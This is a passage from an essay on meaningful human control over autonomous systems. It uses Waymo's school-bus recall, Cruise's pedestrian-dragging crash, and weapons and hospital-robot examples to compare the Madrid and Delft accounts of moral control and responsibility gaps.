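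NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software version from August 20. The cars already had a function that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new version changed how the cars predicted the movements of others. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on to clear the way. The function had not caused this problem before the prediction software changed.

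Events then unfolded as follows:

- **Mid-September 2025:** Waymo deployed the new version widely.
- **September 22:** The first known incident occurred, which Waymo found by monitoring its cars.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers identified the fault while investigating an increase in such incidents.
- **October 30:** A safety committee approved an urgent software fix.
- **November 5 to 17:** Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars.
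- **December 10:** Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the installation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. They received 12 citations related to the fault, but no collision resulted.

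People therefore intervened after the cars had broken the law but before anyone was hurt. Whether this supports step 4 depends on what counts as a bad consequence. If only injuries count, step 4 is false here. But driving past a bus while children are getting off should count too, and the people at Waymo reacted only after this had first happened, though that is still much better than reacting after a death.

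The fix also didn't end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* cites a letter from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents. Five came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place, although some cars did not have the fix until November 17. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children get on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying it believed its software changes were sufficient.

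In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after November 17, 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

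NHTSA has not yet established why the incidents continued. The fix may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes. The number of reports also depends on how many buses carry cameras and how closely schools check the footage.

Waymo had weeks, not 2.5 seconds, to decide whether to keep its cars away from school buses, and it decided to keep driving. People can intervene late because a machine is too fast for them, or because they had time and judged the risk acceptable. The six steps don't distinguish between these two explanations. In the second case, people still have control and can fairly be asked to justify how they used it.

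### Stopping is an action too

In all these examples, the person at least seems to know that they should stop the machine, but stopping it can also injure somebody.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

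Pulling over is normally sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another accident. The engineering firm Exponent examined why the taxi had moved again. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to detect the woman's location and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. Because of these mistakes, the taxi moved on when it should have made an emergency stop.

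A manoeuvre meant to make a machine safe needs a correct picture of the surroundings, just like any other manoeuvre. If a remote supervisor's "stop" button starts an automatic pull-over, the pull-over relies on the same picture that may have caused the emergency, so pressing the button could make things worse even if she does it at the right moment.

A simple rule requiring a car to stay where it is after any collision would have kept the car from dragging the woman. But the rule would also leave a car on a railway crossing after a minor scrape. Engineers could add an exception for railway crossings, but the car would then have to detect that it was on one.

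The people who might have corrected the system also had to find out what it had done. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise acknowledges that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. A regulator who hears only about the first impact may look for a braking problem instead of examining why the car moved afterward.

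### What counts as a safe state

A machine is in a safe state when it no longer endangers anyone. A person has to give the command early enough for the machine to reach that state before the harm occurs. This is much harder with some machines than with others.

A car can often reach a safe state quickly, by stopping at the kerb with its hazard lights on. From 50 km/h it can stop in two seconds. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering association SAE, which means that within their operating limits they should be able to manage failures and stop safely without a driver. But stopping is less safe on a motorway or in a tunnel, and after the first impact in San Francisco the only safe option for the taxi was to stay where it was.

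An aeroplane in the air can't be made safe by switching it off. If a pilot shuts down the engines, the plane keeps moving and still has to land somewhere. Landing safely may take half an hour of correct decisions, so a supervisor who distrusts the controller can't just disconnect it. She needs another controller or a pilot who can fly the plane. A small drone can hover while she decides what to do, but only until its battery runs down, and cutting its motors would drop it on anyone underneath.

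The safe state for a surgical robot can change from one moment to the next. Freezing the arm is fairly safe if the instrument is in open space. If the instrument is holding a blood vessel closed, it should keep its grip. If it is caught in tissue while the patient coughs, holding it rigidly still may tear the tissue, but pulling it out can also go wrong. This is less of a problem when a surgeon steers the arm, because she knows what the instrument is doing. *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* (Guptasarma and Kennedy, 2023) includes remotely operated medical robots among machines that should carry out a person's intention, like a tool. A robot that operated by itself would need somebody who could take over in the middle of a cut, and she would first have to work out what its movements were meant to achieve.

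"Unplug it" in step 4 therefore suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than most machines that could kill someone. If a machine cannot reach a safe state, a person may detect the danger well before any harm occurs and still be unable to prevent it.

### When people can act in time

Step 4 fails most clearly for slow processes. Suppose a learned controller runs the cooling in a vaccine store and lets the temperature rise by one degree every ten minutes. If the vaccines spoil when the store is four degrees too warm, an alarm that sounds at one degree too warm gives somebody half an hour to switch to manual cooling. Nobody needs to understand the controller or watch it continuously. But the alarm needs its own thermometer, because if it shares a faulty one with the controller, neither will detect the rise.

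People can also act before a fast machine causes harm if they recognise early signs of trouble. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Their operators occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to expect this. The software still did not account for such pedestrians, though correcting it did not require quick reactions.

The right warning sign is harder to identify before an accident than after it. Uber's self-driving test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. A manager studying these figures might have worried mainly about how the cars braked. Repeated changes in how the system classified an object near the car's lane would have been a more useful warning. The car's computer had this information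 several seconds before the impact. Engineers can write a rule that slows the car when this happens, or give the job to a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each proposed action and can block it.

Some machines stop and send a question to a person when a situation is unclear. A stationary car is usually in or near a safe state, so stopping may extend the time to harm from seconds to minutes. The person can then look at the camera picture and decide before the car moves, but can still get it wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a remote agent wrongly answered "No" when a Waymo car sent a question about whether a school bus had its signals on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

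This solution works only for machines that can safely wait, and only when they detect that they need help. It doesn't catch silent failures, because a car that classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle in the next lane detects no problem and so doesn't request help. While a car waits for an answer, it is semi-autonomous in the Madrid argument's sense, because a person makes the final decision. This exception to step 4 therefore partly supports the paper's preference for machines that can hand a decision back to a person.

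## What moral control is

According to step 5, a person who can take over a machine only after something has gone wrong does not have moral control over it. Whether this is true depends on what moral control requires. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues, in the Madrid paper, and two philosophers at Delft in the Netherlands give different answers, mainly because they disagree about whether a person has to make a judgement at the moment the machine acts.

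### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues start from a model of action by the philosopher Michael Bratman, which has three elements:

- **Beliefs** represent how things are, and can be true or false.
- **Desires** concern how somebody wants things to be. They can be possible or impossible to fulfil, but not true or false.
- **Intentions** are desires that somebody has committed herself to acting on. They form plans, which have to fit her beliefs, her desires and her other intentions.

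For example, a hospital porter carrying medicine believes that the corridor is clear, wants to reach the ward without knocking anyone over, and intends to take the lift to the third floor.

Engineers use the same model for machines, so it doesn't explain what makes an action moral. To explain that, the paper draws on the Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri, who thought that people define themselves by their choices. A person owns her act because she preferred it to the alternatives, so others can hold her accountable for it. The act also shapes her. For example, a porter who slows down for frail patients every day becomes more considerate.

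Suppose the hospital replaces the porter with a robot. The robot can displace each of the three elements:

- **Beliefs, through its data.** If the engineers recorded the training data in an office building, the data will include few people with walking frames. The hospital's manager may never find out.
- **Desires, through its objective.** Somebody at the manufacturer decided how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a near miss. The hospital adopts this trade-off when it buys the robot.
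- **Intentions, through its decisions.** When the robot meets a patient at a corner, its controller produces a movement that no person has committed herself to.

A program that only recommends a route to the porter can displace her beliefs and desires too, but it leaves the intention to her.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues don't think every such influence ends moral control. In their view, older machines merely extended what people could do, and moral control is at risk when a machine replaces or conditions one of the three elements in a way that people can hardly control or even notice. This criterion is sensible, but it leaves open how much replacement or conditioning is too much. People also take beliefs from newspapers and priorities from employers, and a porter doesn't lose moral control because pharmacy staff tell her which ward comes first.

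Zubiri's idea that acts shape the person seems less useful as a test of control. A surgeon's thousandth routine operation may not change her character, but she still controls what she does. The idea better explains why people might want to keep making moral choices themselves, even if a machine could produce the same results.

### Problems and messes

The paper also uses Hester and Adams's (2017) distinction between a *problem* and a *mess*. A problem has a definite owner and a definite goal, so solving it means finding the best way to reach that goal. A mess is a set of linked problems with different owners. Solving one of them changes the others, and new problems and people may emerge in the process.

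A hospital pharmacy needs to get medicine to the third floor as fast as possible, and an engineer can measure success in minutes. But a fast robot may frighten confused patients into staying in their rooms, which makes more work for the physiotherapists, and nurses may have to keep moving beds out of its way. The hospital has to decide whose difficulties matter most, which it can't do by measuring delivery times.

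A robot reflects a choice about which part of a messy situation to treat as the problem. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues warn that a hospital with a ready-made solution may adopt this choice without noticing. Somebody also has to notice when the situation later changes. If the hospital turns a corridor into a waiting area, the robot may work exactly as before although its task is no longer the same.

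The paper concludes that managing any mess is a moral matter and needs a person. This is probably too strong, since four colleagues trying to schedule a meeting are also in a mess by this definition. But the distinction identifies a kind of judgement that a machine can't supply by getting better at its task.

### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a popular demand in the weapons debate before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with Fischer and Ravizza's (1998) theory of ordinary human action, in which people are morally responsible for an act only if they have *guidance control* over it.

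Guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and do so. An agoraphobic fails this condition if she sees that somebody in the street needs help but can't leave the house to give it. The process must also be the person's own, which means that she understands what effects her choices have and that others may judge her for those choices. Somebody who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

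Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Responding to reasons then becomes the *tracking condition*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They spell this out with an idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a weapon whose commander wants to spare children, the condition comes to roughly this:

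- *If there were children at the target, the system would register them and hold its fire.*
- *If there were no children, it would not register any.*
- *If the commander's moral reasons changed, the system's behaviour would change too.*

Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The robot arm that dropped the soup when researchers moved the basket had a similar fault.

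Researchers can test for tracking without looking inside the machine. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes checking whether a driving model's decisions change systematically in response to explicit human reasons. A controller could therefore pass the tracking condition even if nobody can explain how it works, provided the tests cover enough situations.

The requirement that the process be the person's own becomes the *tracing condition*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash traces back to her decision to drink.

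Tracing therefore requires more than the traceability that a good log provides. Investigators can use a log to find the officer who launched a weapon, but she may not have known what it could do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. This matters before an accident too, because a person who knows both the limits and her own responsibility has a reason to prevent one.

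### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human. Suppose a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, because she wants the military advantage and doesn't care about the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants, she knows what kind of weapon it is, and she is guilty of the result. They consider such control necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

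Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that "reasons" can mean two things. A *motivating* reason is what moves somebody to act, such as a belief that it will rain. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as actual rain. If a commander wrongly believes that a lorry full of refugees carries ammunition, she has a motivating reason to attack it but a normative reason not to. A weapon that tracked her motivating reasons would attack the lorry.

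Veluwenkamp argues that the condition has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts act on motives, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons they have to stop. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the Delft account. The unlawful weapon doesn't respond to the lawful reasons against the attack, so it would presumably no longer meet the condition.

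Another difficulty is that on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons apply to everyone alike. If braking would save a child, that is a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the regulator, so a car that responds to it isn't responding to any one person's reasons. Tracking then can't help establish who is responsible. Veluwenkamp proposes three solutions: reject such theories, go back to motivating reasons, or let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the last.

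In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. Their example is a research leader whose software agent handles her correspondence. As her students' supervisor, she has a reason to make time for them that a journalist who writes to her doesn't share. This answer works well for her but less well for a robot taxi, because a child's safety is a reason for everyone on the road. Baum and colleagues themselves limit their answer to cases with a person in a suitable role. Veluwenkamp offers a simpler solution, in which tracking concerns how the machine should respond and tracing concerns who answers for it.

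### Cars with two driving modes

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that people can either drive themselves or switch to automatic driving. It starts from John Michon's 1985 model, popular in traffic psychology, which divides a driver's tasks into strategic (planning the trip), tactical (manoeuvres such as overtaking) and operational (steering and braking) levels. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that controlling a car takes more than having it respond to you at any one of these levels, because otherwise a passenger who only names a destination would count as being in control.

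They therefore rank reasons by how closely they bear on a movement. The intention to steer right is near the movement, the plan to get home safely is further away, and the law is further still. A car can respond perfectly to near reasons and fail to respond to distant ones.

They think this happened in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. The car did respond to his near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive. The car didn't detect the lorry or recognise that he was in no position to intervene, so it didn't slow down and pull over. Better automation might have given him more control in their sense, even though he would have done less of the driving.

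Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a rule under which a car follows the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving home in fog and would hit a wreck if she kept going straight. The car swerves around it, because she wants to get home safely. In the other, John sees the same wreck and tries to drive past without helping. The car takes the controls away from him, pulls over and tells him to get out and help.

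The example of John's car shows how far apart the two accounts are, though it isn't a recommendation to build one. On the Delft account, the car may be under meaningful human control, because it responds to society's reasons for requiring people to help. On the Madrid account, John has lost moral control of his own act. He didn't choose to stop, so he can take no credit for it, and being made to stop has hardly made him a more helpful person.

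### Influence, operation, responsibility and accountability

Moral control is easy to confuse with several other relations between people and machines. Suppose the hospital robot knocks over a patient.

- A cleaner who left a trolley in the corridor had **causal influence** on the robot's path, but no control over it.
- A technician with a joystick had **operational control**, because she could make the robot turn or stop.
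- The manager had **moral control** over the robot's speed if she judged that it should slow down near frail patients and it does so because of her judgement.
- Anyone whom others can fairly blame for the fall bears **responsibility** for it. This could include the technician if she was too drunk to use the joystick, because she chose to drink.
- Whoever must explain the fall, and perhaps pay for it, has **accountability**. The law can require a manufacturer to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

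A person can have operational control without moral control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator who fires a weapon by reflexively pressing a button whenever a light comes on. She is present and causes the shot, but has no information to base a judgement on.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people should keep three roles. Roughly, a "fail-safe actor" can prevent a malfunction from doing harm, an "accountability attractor" answers for what the weapon does, and a "moral agency enactor" makes the moral decision. An army could fill the first two roles with an emergency switch and a signed acceptance of responsibility, but still have no one making the moral decision.

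Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues explicitly set aside the debate about responsibility and accountability and ask only when people might lose moral control. The fact that a manufacturer will pay for the damage a machine causes therefore doesn't refute them.

### Five test cases

The table applies both accounts to five cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, because only some of the cases appear in the original accounts.

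| Case | Madrid account | Delft account: tracking | Delft account: tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Control, exercised by its designers | Met | Met |
| Landmine | Control at first, lost when the surroundings change | Not met | Met, if whoever laid it understands it |
| Cruise missile without a radio link | Control at launch, doubtful in flight | Met while the target stays as it was | Met, if the commander understands it |
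| Trained dog off the lead | No control while it acts by itself | Largely met, if it obeys | Met, if its handler knows it well |
| Driver with her hands on the wheel who doesn't understand the car | Control, at least formally | Partly met | Not met by her |

A lift's designers can list every combination of buttons, doors and floors, so the lift fits the Madrid paper's exception for machines whose programmers have considered every case. On the Delft account, the lift responds to the passenger's wish to reach the fourth floor and to the engineers' concern that the doors shouldn't crush anybody, and few other moral reasons are relevant to it.

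Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks that the tracking condition is too strict for simple devices. His example is a smart thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. One day she wears a thick sweater, so it cools the office, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous for him. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, but Wood insists that she controls it and has just forgotten her colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it negligently.

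This fits the ordinary meaning of "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that their system includes the owner, who could have changed the setting. But if she forgot to, it is hard to see how the failure to track her reasons shows a lack of control. The tracking condition seems better suited to judging how a whole arrangement works over time than a single incident.

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, points out that a simple landmine responds predictably to a preset trigger rather than selecting a target. Taken literally, the Madrid exception therefore covers the mine as well as the lift. The mine detects only whether something heavy enough is pressing on it, and its designers decided what should happen then. If the war ends and children start taking the path to school, the mine can't detect the change, and the moral decision behind it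 is out of date unless somebody checks whether the original problem still exists.

The mine fails sooner on the Delft account. It would explode under a child as readily as under a soldier, so it doesn't track any reason to spare the child. But if the person who laid it wanted to kill whoever came along, it would pass, for the same reason the unlawful weapon does, unless Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow thinks the debate about autonomous weapons gets interesting only when a weapon is more complex than a landmine. Even so, the mine shows that people can predict a machine perfectly and still have very poor moral control over it.

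Suppose a commander chooses a military depot, checks that no civilians are near and launches a cruise missile from 1,000 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, it takes 67 minutes to arrive. If a school bus breaks down outside the depot in the meantime, the missile will hit it.

On the Madrid account, the commander formed the intention, and the missile extended her reach as older machines do. But nobody can make a decision during the flight, and according to the paper's closing section, moral agency requires a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control doesn't have to be close to the effect in time or space. For them, the important question is how likely the relevant facts are to change in 67 minutes, which depends on whether the depot is in a desert or a town. A radio link would help if somebody were watching the depot and could divert the missile.

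During the Second World War, soldiers trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. An article on the law site Just Security says animals like these are perhaps the best analogy for autonomous weapons, because they act independently and training can change what they do, but they can't learn the law of war or bear responsibility. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War*, which discusses the military use of marine mammals, describes the animal and its handler as a team in which the human must ensure that the animal is properly trained, certified and deployed.

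Step 1 is true of dogs as well as learned controllers, because nobody can read a dog's brain. A good handler can still know what her dog will do around children and call it back. This may be enough for control on the Delft account, but perhaps not on the Madrid account, because nobody makes the decision once the dog is off the lead and nobody has considered every case beforehand. The comparison somewhat favours machines, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, while a new robot may have been on the market for six months.

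If a driver keeps her hands on the wheel while the car steers, but wrongly believes that it will brake for a stationary lorry, she has moral control under the Madrid paper's rule about the loop. The paper's own analysis of beliefs suggests that she doesn't, because she is relying on a false belief about what the car can detect.

On the Delft account, she fails the tracing condition. A manufacturer's engineer could meet it in her place, but only if the engineer accepted responsibility for what the car does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe manufacturers who know their cars' limits and use their terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers. In that case nobody meets the condition. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies a separate question, how far drivers feel they have meaningful control, using questionnaires and measures of behaviour.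 Drivers who feel no control are unlikely to take responsibility, but a driver may feel fully in control because she doesn't know what the car can't detect.

The missile and the driver show most clearly why the verdicts differ. The Madrid account requires a person who can decide at the time the action is due, and there is one in the car but not in the missile. The Delft account requires that reasons make a difference to what happens and that a person understands the machine. The missile strike may meet both conditions and the car neither. The driver's case counts against treating a human in the loop as sufficient for control, and the Madrid paper's own discussion of beliefs supports this. The missile and the dog are harder cases because they depend on whether an earlier judgement can count as control over what happens later.

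Step 5 is therefore close to true by definition on the Madrid account, because taking over afterwards is too late if nobody decides at the time and nobody has foreseen every case. On the Delft account, whether it is true depends on what the machine was responding to before anyone took over. If the hospital robot reliably slows down for frail patients because a manager who knows its limits insisted on it, she may have moral control without using the stop button. If the robot responds to patients only as obstacles, the button lets her end a bad situation but doesn't give her moral control over how the robot treats them until then.

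## Whether moral control is lost when the human is taken out of the loop

The Madrid paper gives no argument for step 5, but one that fits the rest of the paper has three premises:

- To have moral control over an action, a person must judge the situation in which it takes place.
- Designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.
- Because the controller is opaque, they cannot predict what it will do in situations they did not foresee.

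Suppose a hospital robot comes round a corner and finds a visitor kneeling beside a patient who has fainted. If nobody foresaw this scene and nobody can predict what the robot will do, no person has judged its next movement to be right.

The premise about judgement should require only that somebody has judged this kind of situation beforehand and knows roughly what the machine will do in it. The Madrid paper already accepts judgements that people make beforehand, since it makes an exception for machines whose programmers have considered every case. Opacity matters under this requirement because it can deprive people of that knowledge. If the premise instead required somebody to judge the very situation in which the robot moves, the premise about opacity would be superfluous, because even an unattended robot with a ten-line program that anyone can read would be outside moral control.

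### Control in advance

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon in advance, even if nobody can guide it or call it back after launch. He points out that a rule requiring human control over every attack would also forbid missile-defense systems, which often fire without anyone's approval. The rule would create problems for older weapons too, since nobody can call back an artillery shell.

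Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. People can leave the firing loop and still be in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably not working. Wood thinks that a weapon used within these limits extends the commander's will.

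The table lists several kinds of limit with examples from Wood, and adds what people need to know for each to work.

| Limit | Example | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A single grenade can't bring down a tall building | How powerful the weapon is |
| Time and place | Only at night, away from farms | Who and what will be there |
| Sensors | Radar, noise and vibration must all match a tank | What else could match all three |
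| Forbidden targets | A list of markings the weapon must not attack | How reliably the software detects the markings |

If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the commander still had control of the weapon. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. If they are, his decision has had a terrible result, but he did not lack control over the grenade. On this view, people control the processes they start but never all of the results. To have control, though, the commander must not only launch the weapon but also know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

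### What people have to predict

Learned controllers are less predictable than the comparison with a grenade suggests. Nobody can predict where each grenade fragment will land, but tests show how far fragments fly, so the soldier knows roughly who is in danger. Nobody had a comparable figure for the robot arm that dropped a tin of soup after researchers moved the basket five centimetres, and nobody could tell from the arm's earlier successes which changes would be harmless.

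Opacity weakens some of the limits in the table more than others. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away, even if no one understands its software. Limits on time and place also remain fairly effective if people know who will be there. Opacity does the most damage to limits that depend on recognition. Raising the confidence threshold for firing, another of Wood's suggestions, doesn't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

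Requiring several sensors to agree may also help less than expected. Suppose each of the three sensors misidentifies a bulldozer as a tank once in 100 encounters. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million encounters. But a bulldozer, like a tank, is large, loud and heavy, so the other two sensors will probably misidentify any bulldozer that the radar does. In the worst case, all three will be wrong together once in 100 encounters.

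Wood concedes that his argument excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because it assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. He also grants that opaque software can make a weapon less predictable, but he treats this as a possible failure to distinguish soldiers from civilians, not as a lack of control. That is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that the commander be able to foresee what the weapon will do. A commander who can't foresee this fails his test for control, whether or not the weapon also fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

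Waymo's trouble with school buses is a civilian example of how control in advance can fail. The engineers had given the cars two sensible rules, to wait for a school bus and not to block one, which conflicted only after an update to the prediction software. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the fix stops the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay where you are". The correct ranking was easy to see, but nobody noticed that the update had made a ranking necessary. Claims Journal reports that in one of the incidents in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

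Miller (2025) argues that a person's judgement is needed during an attack, even if the weapon is predictable. The law of war forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. How much harm is proportionate depends partly on what is at stake in the battle, which can change while the weapon is on its way. Miller contrasts war with chess, where the board and the rules stay the same. He concludes that armies should not use weapons that nobody can override.

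Wood could reply that commanders should use such weapons only where there is nothing to weigh, for example against trenches in an area that civilians left long ago. Miller's view is similar. He treats control as a matter of degree and thinks some unpredictability may be tolerable if the weapon does not learn during its mission, has a short range and carries a small charge, and if no civilians are near. But he finds it hard to see why anyone would leave out an override that they could include. This is a good practical point, although an override that works by radio is useless when the enemy jams the signal.

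Only the weaker form of the premise about judgement therefore holds. People can control a machine that runs without them, but how much depends on how well they can restrict the situations it meets and predict its response to them. The argument for step 5 is much stronger for a robot that tidies strangers' bedrooms than for a robot arm that does one job behind a fence.

### Responsibility gaps

If nobody controls what a machine does, it may also be unfair to hold anybody responsible for it. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this in 2004, arguing that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. The programmers can't foresee what such a weapon will do, the commander doesn't determine what it attacks, and punishing a machine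 makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using one would be wrong, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death.

*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) divides the lost control into two parts. *Causal control* is control over what a system can do, and *epistemic control* requires knowing how the system will do it. Engineers exercise causal control when they give a car the ability to overtake, but they have epistemic control only if they also understand how the car will use that ability in traffic.

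Engineers can usually predict and control how an ordinary machine behaves. A regulator can test one car of a new type and assume that the thousandth will behave in the same way. Porter and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if each car goes on learning from its own experience, because the cars then start to behave differently from one another. Engineers may also be unable to tell whether a fault comes from the original design or from something the car learned later. They lose some causal control too, because what the machine is able to do can change.

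This argument is stronger for machines that learn in service than for a fleet whose cars all run the same fixed software, as Waymo's affected cars did. Those cars shared a fault, which was bad for safety but made the fault easier to trace. Porter and colleagues also note that ignorance does not always excuse people. An engineer who could have found out that a machine was dangerous but didn't try may still deserve blame.

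Sceptics build on that point. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most of the supposed gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new machines. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when such gaps are supposed to occur and why they would be a problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily cause a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

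In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define the gap more precisely as a case in which a machine has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They think this never happens. In some cases the harm was an accident, so blame isn't fitting. In the others, someone is indirectly to blame because they could have prevented the harm earlier.

Suppose the hospital's manager puts the robot on a ward for confused patients, although its maker has tested it only in offices. If it knocks somebody over at night while she is asleep, she cannot intervene, but she can still be to blame for putting it there. Suppose instead that the maker tested the robot thoroughly on wards like hers, she checked the results, and the robot fails in a way that no reasonable person would have looked for. Then it seems right to call the fall an accident.

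This deals with many cases, but the line between an accident and negligence is least clear for opaque machines, because nobody knows how much testing is enough if nobody knows what the controller responds to. A company could also benefit from calling every surprise an accident. A defender of responsibility gaps can add that when a company knowingly sells an unpredictable machine, the machine's unpredictable behaviour is not an accident in the usual sense. Miller would agree, but contrary to Sparrow, he concludes that politicians, commanders or designers are responsible for the result if they knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway.

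### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate about blame distracts from a more practical problem, the *control gap*. They use "moral control" for an agent's own ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent's causal control exceeds the moral control it should have or at least imitate. The hospital robot has enough causal control to break a hip, but it can't recognise that this would be wrong.

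They propose a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and suggest four ways to do so: giving the machine moral agency, putting it under meaningful human control, safety engineering (such as a padded bumper or a low top speed), and social control. The first is not available today if, as they usually assume, autonomous machines are not moral agents.

People can act on this approach before anybody gets hurt, whereas arguing about who will deserve the blame doesn't make the robot any safer. A padded bumper makes the lack of moral control less dangerous, but it doesn't give anyone moral control over the robot in the Madrid paper's sense. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable on a ward full of frail people, and according to the Madrid paper, a person should make that kind of moral judgement.

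### Responsibility that several people share

Miller's answer to the gap is collective responsibility, by which he means responsibility that several individuals hold jointly. In his example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the man from several angles and confirms that he is, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. None of them did everything, but each shares responsibility for the man's death with the others because they acted together for a common end.

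Miller adds that institutions can create responsibilities that didn't exist before. If no one in a hospital has the task of checking whether a robot's route still suits the patients, the hospital can give that task to a particular nurse, with the time and authority to do it. She can then be at fault for not checking. People can therefore repair a gap in responsibility before an accident as well as after one.

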